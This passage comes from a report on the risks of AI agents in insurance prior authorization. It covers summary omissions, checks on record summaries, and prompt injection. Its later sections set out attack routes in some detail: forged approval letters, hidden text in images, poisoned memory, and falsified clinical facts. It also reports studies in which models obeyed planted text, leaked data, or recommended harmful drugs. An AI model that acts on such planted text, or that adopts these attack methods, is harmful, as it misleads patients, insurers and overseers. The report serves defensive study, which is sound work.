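| Neupane and colleagues | 500 hospital notes with made-up identifiers; 200 simulated access requests | Identifiers caught by redaction, correct access decisions, speed |
| Tripathi and colleagues | 107,800 runs on hospital discharge summaries | PHI exposure under the access policy, leakage after redaction, clinical usefulness |
| Maiti | Nine agents in production over 90 days | Security faults found and fixed |
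| Lee and colleagues | 374,000 trials on 100 synthetic patients | Needless calls, silent access, gate errors |

Neupane and colleagues report that redaction caught 97.6% of 2,350 identifiers, so it missed about 56. The notes came from a public dataset whose owners had already removed the real identifiers, so the researchers had a language model fill in new ones. Real notes, with nicknames and misspellings, are likely to be harder to redact. The access rules gave the right answer 99.1% of the time, but those requests already had a role and a sensitivity level attached, and most of the work is in assigning the levels correctly across a real chart.

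Tripathi and colleagues measured exposure and usefulness together, which comes closer to answering the question an insurer would ask. They report that the layers substantially reduced exposure, kept the output useful for authorised roles, and resisted the prompt injection they tried. Their abstract gives no rates, so it can't be used to compare the layers with the gates in the silent access study.

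Maiti reports the only results from live agents. An AI agent serving as an automated auditor found four high-severity problems with stored credentials, and the company fixed them. An attacker could use such credentials to reach patient data. But the allowlists name services such as GitHub and Slack, so the agents seem to have done mainly engineering and operations work. The results give little evidence about whether an agent reading charts would open too many of them.

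An insurer can use the marker method to measure how often its own agent opens, keeps or passes on patient data it does not need. The insurer would load synthetic patients into a test copy of its chart system, put markers in the psychiatric notes and other records that the injection review does not need, and run the agent on a few hundred requests. It would then check the log to see how often the agent opened those records, and search the agent's summaries, memory and outgoing calls for the markers to see where the data went.

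## Checking a record summary before a decision rests on it

An agent that opens only the records it needs can still summarise them wrongly. In the injection case, suppose the patient had seven weeks of physiotherapy at a practice across town and got no relief. The agent reads the physiotherapist's discharge letter in the chart, but its summary covers only the leg pain, the scan and the anti-inflammatory drugs, and leaves out the physiotherapy. The agent compares the summary with the coverage criterion, finds too little conservative treatment, and sends the request to a clinician as apparently ineligible, with a summary that is true but incomplete.

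### How summaries go wrong

Researchers usually separate invented facts, which they call hallucinations, from inaccuracies, which contradict something in the record. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) reports both in GPT-4's summaries of emergency notes. In one case, GPT-4 filled a redacted gap with a diagnosis of vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. In 11 others, it listed specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged. If the insurer's agent invented a course of physiotherapy in the same way, it would approve the injection.

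Summaries can also get dates wrong. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which lets Stanford clinicians ask questions about a patient's chart. Its errors mostly involved the order of events, mixed-up numbers, who had done what, or the overall plan of care. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) also lists wrong dates and sequences among the main errors. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, surgeons gave the lowest correctness score 17 times, 14 of them for apparent mistakes in counting days since the operation. Checking a criterion that requires six weeks of treatment depends on correct dates. A model can also report a plan as an event, so that "refer for six weeks of physiotherapy" becomes six weeks completed.

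A summary can include another patient's data if the agent fetches the wrong chart or if someone has scanned a letter into the wrong chart. The summary still reads normally because the facts are real and have a source. Studies of summary errors generally give the model one patient's record at a time, so their error rates are of little use for estimating how often this happens.

A summary can match the chart and still be wrong about the patient, because some errors start in the chart. Clinicians often paste old notes into new ones, so "declined physiotherapy" can remain in the notes for months after the patient has started going. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) points out that even after a clinician corrects a mistake, the old version stays in earlier documents.

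Misleading emphasis is harder to identify. A summary might open with three missed physiotherapy sessions and mention the nine attended ones at the end. This Week Health's *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy*, a notice of a medical journal article, warns that differences between summaries might affect clinicians' decisions, but little has been done to measure how much. Deliberate falsification can also produce any of these errors and needs separate defences.

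### Why omissions are hardest to spot

A checker can find an invented fact by checking each statement in the summary against the record, but an omission leaves no statement to check. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) explains that to find an omission, the checker has to review the chart, decide which facts matter, and then see whether the summary covers them. In that study, the notes for a hospital stay averaged about 580 sentences.

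Models have the same difficulty. Fox, Markham and colleagues, who run such checks commercially, tested models that compare a clinical note with a transcript of the consultation (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026). They made flawed copies of correct notes, removing one fact in 293 cases and adding or altering one in 202. They measured how often eight versions of the checker scored the flawed copy below the original, counting ties as half.

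The checkers scored 79% to 94% on added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% on omissions. Guessing would score 50%. Two versions that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the correct ones.

People may not have this blind spot for omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors, with similar rates for omissions and factual mistakes. Both rates are poor, even though a message is much shorter than a chart.

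### How often summaries contain errors

Hospital studies add evidence on how much the errors matter. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) had physicians compare the two kinds of summary without knowing who wrote them. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot in which 11 physicians received AI drafts every morning and reported errors. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) collected physicians' comments on the summary tool built into Epic's widely used record system.

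The harm scores below run from 0 to 7, where 4 means potential for permanent harm.

| Study | Model and sample | Who judged | Invented facts | Omissions | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4, 100 emergency visits | Emergency physicians | In 42% of summaries | In 47% of summaries | Average 0.57 per error; 3 errors at 4 or above |
| *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* | One language model, 100 hospital stays | 22 physicians | 2.91 errors of all kinds per summary | Included in the 2.91 | Average 0.84 per summary; 1 summary at 4 or above |
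| Kahl and colleagues | GPT-4, 147 summaries | 10 physicians | 5 comments | 46 comments | Not scored |
| Stanford | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 summaries | Physicians on the unit | In 2% of summaries | In 25% of summaries | 88 summaries with none; 1 likely to cause moderate harm |
| Shah and colleagues | ChatEHR, 719 summaries | Automated check | 0.73 per summary | Not measured | Not scored |
| Lin and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 summaries | 2 clinicians | Not measured | 5.64 per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | Not scored |

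Summaries left out details more often than they invented them in every study here that counted both. The rates depend heavily on method. For example, 15 of the 48 inventions Williams and colleagues catalogued were guesses at text redacted for privacy, and an insurer's agent would rarely encounter such redactions.

The two studies of Gemini 2.5 Pro differ even more. Physicians in the pilot noticed omissions in a quarter of the summaries. When Lin and colleagues showed two clinicians a list of possible omissions, both confirmed at least one in 24 of 25 summaries. Each item came with a short AI-written background note, and the list contained no decoys, so it may have encouraged agreement. But the pilot physicians were reading drafts during a working day and probably missed many omissions.

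It also matters whether a hallucination rate is per sentence or per summary. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports that published rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The low figure comes from a study by Asgari and colleagues, described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, and is a share of 12,999 sentences. If hallucinations occurred independently, a 20-sentence summary at that rate would have about a one in four chance of containing at least one. Asgari and colleagues judged 44% of the hallucinations significant enough to affect diagnosis or management, and found an omission rate of 3.45%.

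Most of these models are now old, and current ones probably invent less, but they still leave things out. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) tested ten models on realistic made-up charts, and the best one missed roughly half of the clinically relevant findings when it summarised a chart.

Human summaries also contain errors, so they are an imperfect standard for comparison. In the blinded discharge study, physicians' own summaries averaged 1.82 errors. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* reports a significant omission by a clinician too.

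The harm scores are reassuring about patient injury, but they don't measure whether an error would change a coverage decision. Leaving a course of physiotherapy out of the summary would score close to zero for harm, but it would determine the outcome of the injection case.

Only one summary in the Stanford pilot was rated by a physician as likely to cause moderate harm. It correctly stated that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the treatment course was already complete and that the oral drugs were preventive and for an unrelated condition. These omissions changed the meaning of a true statement. Independent reviewers later judged that the summary posed no risk.

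### AI-written authorization letters

Facts can also go missing before the insurer receives anything. Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, had three models each write request letters for 45 made-up cases in five specialties, 135 letters in total. Average scores ranged from 11.69 to 11.98 out of 12, and the researchers detected no invented clinical details.

That result is weaker than it sounds. The prompt contained the full clinical history, so the models didn't have to find anything in a chart, and the researchers checked only five letters in detail for inventions. The administrative gaps were much clearer:

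| Letters containing the element, out of 45 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing code for the service | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| Length of authorization requested | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Place of service | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| Follow-up plan | 3 | 12 | 4 |

Awan and Raza recommend that ordinary software fill in details such as billing codes from the clinic's own systems. This is safer than having the model generate them, because a model without the billing code in its input can only supply one from its training data or by guesswork.

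The researchers also withheld the insurers' criteria to test the models' existing knowledge. In a case about knee injections, all three letters described the patient's earlier treatments, but none explained that those treatments met the plan's requirement. A clinic can avoid this omission by giving the model the criteria.

### Linking each statement to its source

The first check on a summary is that every statement links to the passage it came from. The program that calls the model can number each passage beforehand and require the model to cite those numbers. The program then confirms that each cited passage exists, belongs to this patient and contains any words the summary quotes from it. This catches some made-up statements and some data from the wrong chart without a second model.

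A valid link doesn't prove that the linked passage supports the statement. Chung and colleagues built VeriFact to check automatically whether a patient's record supports a summary. It splits the summary into separate statements, retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the record for each one, and has a model label the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed.

The researchers tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements from hospital summaries of 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement. On AI-written summaries, VeriFact matched the answer the clinicians settled on for up to 92.7% of sentences, while individual clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7%.

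Most of those statements were supported, which makes high agreement easier to reach. When at least one clinician had marked a statement as not supported, the clinicians agreed only 31% of the time, so the answers are least certain for the statements that most need checking.

False alarms can be a bigger problem. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a model checking 52 mental health summaries flagged 262 possible errors, of which human reviewers confirmed 39. False alarms averaged more than four per summary, enough to make a busy reviewer stop reading the flags. The model was much better at identifying which summaries contained any error, so its flags could help an insurer choose which summaries to read closely.

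Automated checkers also miss errors. On one set of consultation notes in *CARE* (2026), the automated labels caught only 48% of the sentences that clinicians identified as unsupported. The ChatEHR error counts come from an automated method adapted from VeriFact, so they are similarly uncertain.

Fact-checking can still be useful inside a summarising system. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians judged 97 of 104 summaries accurate. The other seven mainly involved rare illnesses and the timing of events. But VeriFact cannot detect omissions, and it treats everything in the chart as true, including mistakes copied forward from earlier notes.

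### Putting the decisive facts in fixed fields

The next check is to take the few facts the criterion depends on out of the prose. For the injection, the agent would fill in a form like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First physiotherapy session | 2 March | Discharge letter |
| Last physiotherapy session | 22 April | Discharge letter |
| Sessions attended | 9 | Discharge letter |
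| Result | No relief | Discharge letter |
| Earlier steroid injections | Not found in records searched | None |

The program can then calculate that treatment lasted 51 days, more than six weeks, instead of relying on the model's arithmetic. The form should also distinguish "not found" from "did not happen". If the agent overlooks the discharge letter, the physiotherapy fields will read "not found", and the clinician will see that information is missing, which the prose summary did not show.

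Experiments by Fox and colleagues support this approach. Detection improved when they stopped asking whether anything was missing and instead used a list of facts to check one by one. One version caught 24.6% of omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct notes, while another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

Both still missed most omissions. These were especially hard to catch when the note repeated the missing fact elsewhere, because the remaining mention made the note look complete. A coverage criterion should be easier to check, since it lists in advance the few facts to look for. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* also reports that a panel of models could replicate experts' judgement of whether key facts were present.

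### Searching for evidence against the decision

A fixed field helps only if the agent finds the fact that belongs in it. Before anyone acts on a provisional decision, there should be a separate search for evidence that would overturn it. If the injection looks ineligible, the search should cover physiotherapy recorded under other names, at other practices and in the insurer's own payment records. If the injection looks eligible, the search should cover missed sessions and exercises that a doctor recommended but the patient never did.

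The second search matters because the agent can approve requests by itself. If the summary leaves out that the patient stopped after three sessions, the agent could approve the request, and no clinician would see the case. Whatever runs the search should work from the record and the criterion, without reading the summary, so that it doesn't repeat the summary's omissions. It should also read only the fields on the field list.

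OmitEHR is a more general way to search for omissions. Lin and colleagues used records from 5,000 hospital stays to train a small model to predict which sentences clinicians would include in a summary. For a new patient, the software ranks every sentence in the notes, and a language model checks whether the summary covers the top 100. The software then shows the reviewer any of those sentences that the summary doesn't cover.

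Two clinicians reviewed 250 sentences that OmitEHR had suggested as possible omissions, ten for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 56% as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28%. When a general language model ranked the sentences instead, the figures were 33% and 7%. Checking a summary with OmitEHR took under 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents.

Nobody read the full records, so the number of omissions OmitEHR missed is unknown. OmitEHR also learned what belongs in an account of a hospital stay from doctors at just one hospital. A few weeks of physiotherapy might matter little in such an account but decide a coverage request, so an insurer should search the record directly for the facts its criterion requires.

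### Showing conflicts and opening the source

Entries in a patient's record often contradict each other. The family doctor may have written "completed physiotherapy" while the physiotherapist wrote in their last note that the patient stopped after three sessions. A model writing a smooth summary may include only one of these accounts. The agent should show both passages side by side, with their authors and dates, and leave the clinician to resolve the conflict.

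Choosing the newest note automatically isn't safe, because it may contain old text that someone pasted in. Repetition can also mislead, because ten copies of one sentence are still one piece of evidence. If the insurer has paid for nine physiotherapy sessions but has no notes from them, it makes sense to ask for the notes before deciding.

In the last check, the clinician opens the source of any fact that decides the case. Kahl and colleagues found that the Epic tool had described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as moderate when the cardiologist had called it severe. A reader could have caught the error only by looking at the cardiologist's note. For the injection, the clinician would need to open one letter, which is much less work than rereading the chart.

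When the agent reports a fact as "not found", the clinician has no source passage to check. If that missing fact is the reason for a likely denial, the screen should list which records the agent searched and which it could not reach, and the clinician should search again or call the clinic. Software can disable the decision button until the clinician has opened the source, but it can't make anyone read it, and reviewers often accept a poor summary anyway.

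### What missed omissions add up to

Suppose an insurer's agent summarises 10,000 requests, and 300 of the summaries (3%) omit a fact that should change the decision. Reviewers would miss 60 of these omissions if they caught 80%, and 240 if they caught 20%. These figures are assumed, but 20% is not far below the share of the planted errors in patient messages that physicians caught.

An automated check would help, at a price. At the better of the two detection rates from Fox and colleagues, it would catch about 111 of the 300 omissions and wrongly flag about 600 of the other 9,700 summaries. Only about one flag in six would be real. If someone resolved every flag correctly and reviewers caught the same share of what remained, the results would be:

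| Share of omissions reviewers catch | Missed by reviewers alone | Missed with the automated check first |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 38 |
| 20% | 240 | 151 |

The real benefit would probably be smaller, because people and software may well miss the same hard cases. Appeals would catch few of the missed omissions. If all 240 led to denials, and patients appealed at the 11.7% rate seen in Medicare Advantage, only about 28 would be reviewed again.

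## How manipulated context changes a decision

Checks on a summary compare it with the record, so they offer little protection when the record itself is false. Someone who wants the spinal injection approved can slip a false page into the clinic's documents without breaking into the insurer's systems, and the insurer's agent will read it along with the rest.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

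The model processes its whole context, from the insurer's instructions to the text of the records, as one long sequence and predicts what comes next. Developers label each part, for example as an instruction or a tool result, and train models to give instructions more weight. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and no software enforces the weighting the model learned in training.

Databases once had a similar problem. An attacker could type a command into a form field, and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and field contents separately. Language models have no equivalent separation, because a model has to understand a document to summarise it. Medical records are also full of legitimate instructions, such as advice to continue an exercise or a request to forward a letter. The agent has to report these without acting on them.

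*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a paper on healthcare agents, warns that ordinary data tampering can become prompt injection when data and instructions share a prompt. Someone with permission to edit a single database field may therefore be able to steer any agent that reads it.

Prompt injection is direct when an attacker types instructions to the model, and indirect when the attacker puts them in a document, email or record that the model reads later. The insurer's agent is mostly exposed to indirect injection, because outsiders send it documents but do not chat with it. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), planted instructions can affect which tool an agent picks, what values it fills in, and how it interprets earlier results. In the injection case, the agent might skip the search for physiotherapy notes, set the request's status to "approved", or count two weeks of treatment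 as six.

### How altered text reaches the agent

Almost anything the agent reads can carry altered text:

| Route | Who can put text there | Possible effect on the injection request |
|---|---|---|
| Referral letter or clinic note | The clinic's staff or their drafting software | Reports physiotherapy that never happened |
| Scanned attachment | Anyone who can add a page to the fax or upload | Shows an approval the insurer never gave |
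| Portal message | The patient, or someone using the patient's account | Asks the agent to skip a check |
| Image | Whoever prepares the image | Contains writing that people overlook but the model reads |
| Retrieved guideline | Anyone who can edit the document library | Shortens the required six weeks |
| Another agent's message | An agent that has itself read altered text | Reports the treatment check as passed |
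| Stored memory | Any user whose conversations the agent saves | Points to another patient's history |

Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, name imported clinical notes and outside documents as routes into software connected to a record system. An altered guideline could affect every request the insurer judges by it, rather than the single request affected by a false attachment. Messages between agents are risky because the receiving agent may treat them as finished work. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) deals with defending medical systems built from several agents.

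A person looking at the page may not see planted text. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists invisible characters, file metadata and images among the places it can be hidden. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues first released the study, an early demonstration of such attacks in medicine, in 2024. According to Goh and colleagues' summary, instructions hidden in text or images made models significantly worse at detecting malignant lesions. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested 2024 models on reading images, without records or tools.

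### False facts carry no suspicious wording

A filter can look for text that addresses the software, as a planted instruction does, but a false clinical fact has no such sign. A false report that a patient finished physiotherapy can use exactly the same words as a true one.

Models tend to accept false information in the material they are given. *Multi model assurance analysis* tested how often six models would elaborate on an invented medical detail. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai wrote 300 short patient cases for the test, each containing one invented laboratory test, sign or condition. One of the researchers concluded that "a single misleading phrase" can produce a confident but wrong answer, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. A later study from the same school, which used more than a million prompts and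 nine models, found that models can repeat false medical claims placed in realistic hospital notes, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026).

Part of a record-summarising agent's job is to repeat what is in the notes. The agent usually can't verify whether the patient attended physiotherapy. It makes a mistake if it writes that the patient completed physiotherapy when its only evidence is a letter from the clinic.

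Forging a document has also become easier. In *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails*, Yadav and Yadav (2026) asked three models to change names, dates and diagnoses on doctors' excuse notes, making 2,100 requests to each. Gemini 2.5 refused none and GPT-image-1.5 refused 3.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every request involving an image, but only 7% of those that gave the note as plain text.

They then showed the most convincing forgeries, mixed with unaltered notes, to 116 people recruited online. The participants flagged about 36% of the forgeries and 44% of the unaltered notes. Insurance staff might do better because they see more medical paperwork, and the notes came from public templates that may have looked odd to begin with. Still, an insurer shouldn't count on someone noticing a forged page by its appearance.

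### Who gains from a changed decision

The clinic gets paid if the insurer approves the injection, and the patient may not want to wait six weeks for relief. The clinic also assembles most of what the agent reads. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the same conflict of interest in grant review, where the applicant writes the document that the model evaluates.

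Letting the agent approve requests but never deny them protects patients from automated denials, but it also lets anyone who wants an approval get one without a person looking at the case. Fewer outsiders gain from a denial, although someone inside the insurer might, for example by cutting costs.

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, consider attacks by insiders such as documentation staff and data analysts, whose jobs already give them the access they need. Insiders' goals could include personal gain, sabotage and harm to particular groups of patients. In one scenario, people attend fake visits with scripted histories, and an AI scribe writes the false facts into otherwise genuine notes. The researchers estimate that this would cost $50,000 to $200,000 and rate their confidence in the scenario as low.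 All of their scenarios are projections, and most involve corrupting a model's training data rather than one patient's record.

A clinic that forged an approval would be committing fraud, and investigators could trace the page back to it. A hidden instruction would be especially hard to explain away, so a clinic would probably be more tempted to insert a false fact, which could pass for a clerical error. The false fact might also be an actual clerical error, for instance if the clinic's drafting software invented a course of treatment. The insurer's agent cannot tell a deliberate falsehood from a mistake, and both result in the same wrong approval.

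### A forged approval in the injection case

Suppose the patient has had only two weeks of physiotherapy. One page of the clinic's upload looks like a letter from the insurer and states that the insurer has already approved the injection. The page contains no instructions, hidden or otherwise. As the claim moves through the workflow, each step drops something that would help a later reader judge it:

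| Step | What the next reader receives | What that reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Software extracts the text | The words on the page | The letterhead, the fonts and any sign of editing |
| The search tool returns a passage | The passage, perhaps with a file name | That the clinic supplied the page |
| The agent writes its summary | A sentence stating that the insurer approved the injection | That this is a claim made in an attachment |
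| The agent fills in the form | "Earlier approval: yes" | The wording and date of the letter |
| The program routes the request | The status "approved" | That nobody confirmed the six weeks of treatment |
| Someone opens a later request | A real approval in the insurer's own system | Any trace of the forged letter |

The most damaging loss of source information occurs when the agent summarizes the page. Until then, a careful reader could still ask who sent it. The summary puts the claim in the agent's words on the insurer's screen, where it looks like the insurer's own information about its decisions.

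The usual checks on a summary would not catch this. The summary's link to the letter would work, the letter would name the right patient, and the linked passage would support the summary's statement. Even if the routing program is ordinary code that prompt injection cannot affect, it would correctly apply its rule to a false value.

The agent would then approve the injection. If the insurer sent the case to a clinician anyway, the clinician would see "Earlier approval: yes" on the insurer's own form and have little reason to open the attachment. The false claim can also affect later requests. When the clinic asks for a second injection, it can cite a real approval, which the insurer's own records would confirm.

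The forged letter works even on a model that never follows planted instructions. A page that openly told the agent to mark the request as approved would work only if the model obeyed it, and a reader or filter might notice the odd wording.

Models tend to accept claims of approval, as the silent access study found with patient identifiers. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on an agent with access to customer records. The attacker planted a fake email thread implying that the user had agreed to share data. The agent inferred consent and sent confidential data to the attacker. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests whether agents that manage computer networks act when the only authorization appears in untrusted text. An insurer could run a similar test with forged approval letters.

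### What the medical studies found

#### Simulated medical advice

In the best-known medical study, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated conversations between patients and three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one on every model three times with planted text and three times without, for 216 conversations in total.

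The planted text promoted an unsuitable treatment. In some scenarios it used the patient's details to make the treatment sound sensible, and in others it cited made-up studies and guidelines. The model gave an unsafe recommendation at the main decision point in 102 of 108 conversations with planted text (94%) and in 4 of 108 without it. In 75 of the conversations with planted text, the model was still giving the unsafe advice two turns later.

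The researchers also tried a refined attack on three flagship models of the time, running one scenario five times on each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four. Without the planted text, none of them recommended it. Five runs are too few to estimate how often the attack succeeds, since a model that fails only half the time would sometimes fail five times in a row. But they show that the attack could work on models much stronger than the small ones.

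In both experiments, the planted text was in the patient's message, as if malicious code in the browser had changed the message before it was sent. This placement favours the attacker because models are trained to do what the user asks. A clinic's attachment reaches the insurer's agent as a document rather than as a user's message.

#### Planted text in retrieved documents

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) compares attacks that plant text in the user's question with attacks that plant it in a retrieved document. The benchmark has 9,697 items, but most are harmless or borderline questions. Only 1,226 are attacks, 644 through the user's question and 582 through a retrieved document. The paper tests 13 models, all with downloadable weights and some with extra medical training.

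Another model scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. An attack succeeded if the score was 2 or more, and a score of 3 or more counted as severe harm. Results for five of the models, with no added defences, were:

| Model | Severe harm, text in question | Severe harm, text in document | Attack success, text in document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 65.7% | 7.8% | 53.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 67.2% | 26.6% | 56.2% |
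| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.6% | 37.5% | 59.4% |
| Meditron-70B | 94.0% | 53.1% | 81.2% |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 94.0% | 64.1% | 92.2% |

According to the paper's introduction, text in documents does several times more severe harm in high-risk categories, but the overall results show the reverse for all 13 models. The results also suggest that extra medical training does not protect models, since Meditron and MMed-Llama both had it and did badly.

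The last column matters most to an insurer because a change too small to count as severe harm, such as two weeks of treatment becoming six, can alter a coverage decision. When the text was in a document, even Qwen-2.5-72B gave a harmful answer to more than half of the attacks, though it rarely did severe harm.

The exact rates are uncertain. The percentages imply that each model faced only about 67 attacks in questions and 64 in documents. Qwen-2.5-72B also scored the answers, including its own. Every document attack gave the model the altered text, so the rates don't measure how often an agent would find such a document by itself.

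#### Newer models working as agents

Chen and colleagues built simulated workplaces in 14 fields, including medical services, and tested newer models there as agents with working tools. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's goal, such as sending data or making a payment. The table shows results for indirect attacks, in which an honest user gives the agent a normal task and someone else has planted the malicious text. The second column names the software that runs the agent's loop.

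| Model | Agent software | Attack success, medical | Attack success, all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenClaw | 19.1% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenClaw | 48.2% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google ADK | 49.1% | 55.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 51.7% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenClaw | 65.9% | 41.7% |

GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.2 in the same software, so newer models may be improving quickly. But a model that does well overall can still do poorly on medical tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the lowest failure rates across all fields, yet it failed about twice as often in medical tasks.

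These rates are not the odds that an ordinary attacker would succeed, because Chen and colleagues first selected attacks that worked on an agent running GPT-5.1, then tested only those on other agents. Some attacks also altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which a clinic sending documents could not do. None of these medical studies covers the models that have since succeeded GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

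The same researchers also tested legal agents, which may be closer to an insurer's agents because they also work from case files. Attackers planted fake instructions from senior partners in case notes and stored documents, and agents often treated them as real. GPT-5.2 carried out the attacker's goal in 66% of the legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 9.5%, but it was less resistant when the planted text looked like a routine step, such as copying someone in on a draft.

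When Claude Opus 4.6 did resist, it typically ignored the planted text and finished its task without comment. An insurer's agent that behaved this way would make the right decision but leave the altered document in the file, and nobody would know that someone had tried to deceive it.

### Poisoned memory

Memory poisoning plants false information in an agent's saved memory so that it affects later cases. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tested it in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026) on an agent that answers questions about health records and uses one memory for all the hospital's staff. The attacker, an ordinary user who could only ask questions, worded them so that the agent would save a false note redirecting one patient's number to another's. When someone later asked about the first patient, the agent would look up the second patient's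 records.

The researchers tried 50 wordings on one pair of patients. For each new question, the agent retrieved the three saved entries with the most similar text. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six genuine entries, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to about 7% and 0%. Retrieving ten entries instead of three raised the success rates to 38% and 27%, because the false notes were more likely to be retrieved.

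The attack may be easier in a real hospital than the researchers conclude. They say it would be hard because a hospital's system would hold far more genuine entries. Those entries protect a patient by matching new questions about that patient better than the false note does. But a patient making a first authorization request may have no entries, however large the memory is, and so would be close to the empty-memory case. The researchers' filter for suspicious entries also failed on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave 54 poisoned entries a perfect trust score and saved them.

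In the injection case, a poisoned memory could lead the agent to cite only genuine notes, but from a different patient who had completed physiotherapy. The study tested small models that are now old, and it covered looking up facts about patients rather than approving care.

### How far the results carry over to coverage decisions

No published study appears to have tested prompt injection on prior authorization or claims decisions. The closest work is Awan and Raza's test of AI-written request letters, which did not include an attacker. The MPIB benchmark excludes administrative and legal questions, so it offers no direct evidence on coverage decisions either.

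An insurer's agent should have the same weakness, because it also reads instructions and outside documents as one text. The rates will probably differ, but it is hard to say whether they would be higher or lower. The agent follows set stages and can take only a few actions, which gives an attacker less room than a chatbot that can recommend anything. The 94% figure also comes from attacks in the user's own message, where MPIB suggests they do the most harm.

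A model has strong reasons to refuse to recommend thalidomide to a pregnant patient, and even Claude 3 Haiku refused in all three attempts. Approving a spinal injection, however, is routine, so nothing about the action itself would make a model suspicious.

Chen and colleagues' tests of financial agents suggest that an attack is much more likely to succeed if it only alters an action the agent was already going to take. Attacks that changed only the quantity in a planned trade succeeded 40.7% of the time on average, compared with 3.2% for attacks that tried to take over the whole portfolio. An authorization agent is always about to set a status, so an attacker only needs to change which status it sets. An insurer should therefore be wary of treating a model's refusal to give dangerous medical advice as evidence that it is safe.

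### Whether anyone has done this

As of December 2026, no case of prompt injection against a healthcare agent appears to have been publicly confirmed. The clearest example in a working product was EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general office assistant. An attacker could have emailed planted text that made the assistant leak the user's data without the user clicking on anything (Armitage, 2025, *Prompt injection attacks*). Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

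The Johns Hopkins exposure that Diaz reports came from a worker's upload, not from planted text. *OpenAI's Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions* (Robinson, 2026) treats an incident involving Australia's public health insurance scheme as a lesson in a different problem, monitoring agents as they become more autonomous.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. A patient wrongly denied care may appeal, but nobody has much reason to complain about a wrongful approval. The patient gets the injection, the clinic gets paid, and the insurer's files show an approved request. If the attack exposed no patient data, HIPAA's breach rule would probably not require the insurer to report it. An auditor who later found the forged letter might well record it as ordinary billing fraud, without learning that only an agent had read it.

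## Protecting decisions from manipulated context

The forged approval letter worked because a sentence on a page the clinic supplied became a value in the insurer's own form. The insurer can build the workflow so that outside text cannot set that value, however the model interprets it. It can also try to make the model better at recognising text it should not trust, but this is much less dependable.

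*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an automated attacker that kept revising its attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked used ordinary code to check the model's output, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. A leaked secret is much easier to detect with code than a wrong coverage decision, so an insurer needs more than an output check.

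### Defences that hold even if the model is fooled

#### Reading approvals from the system that records them

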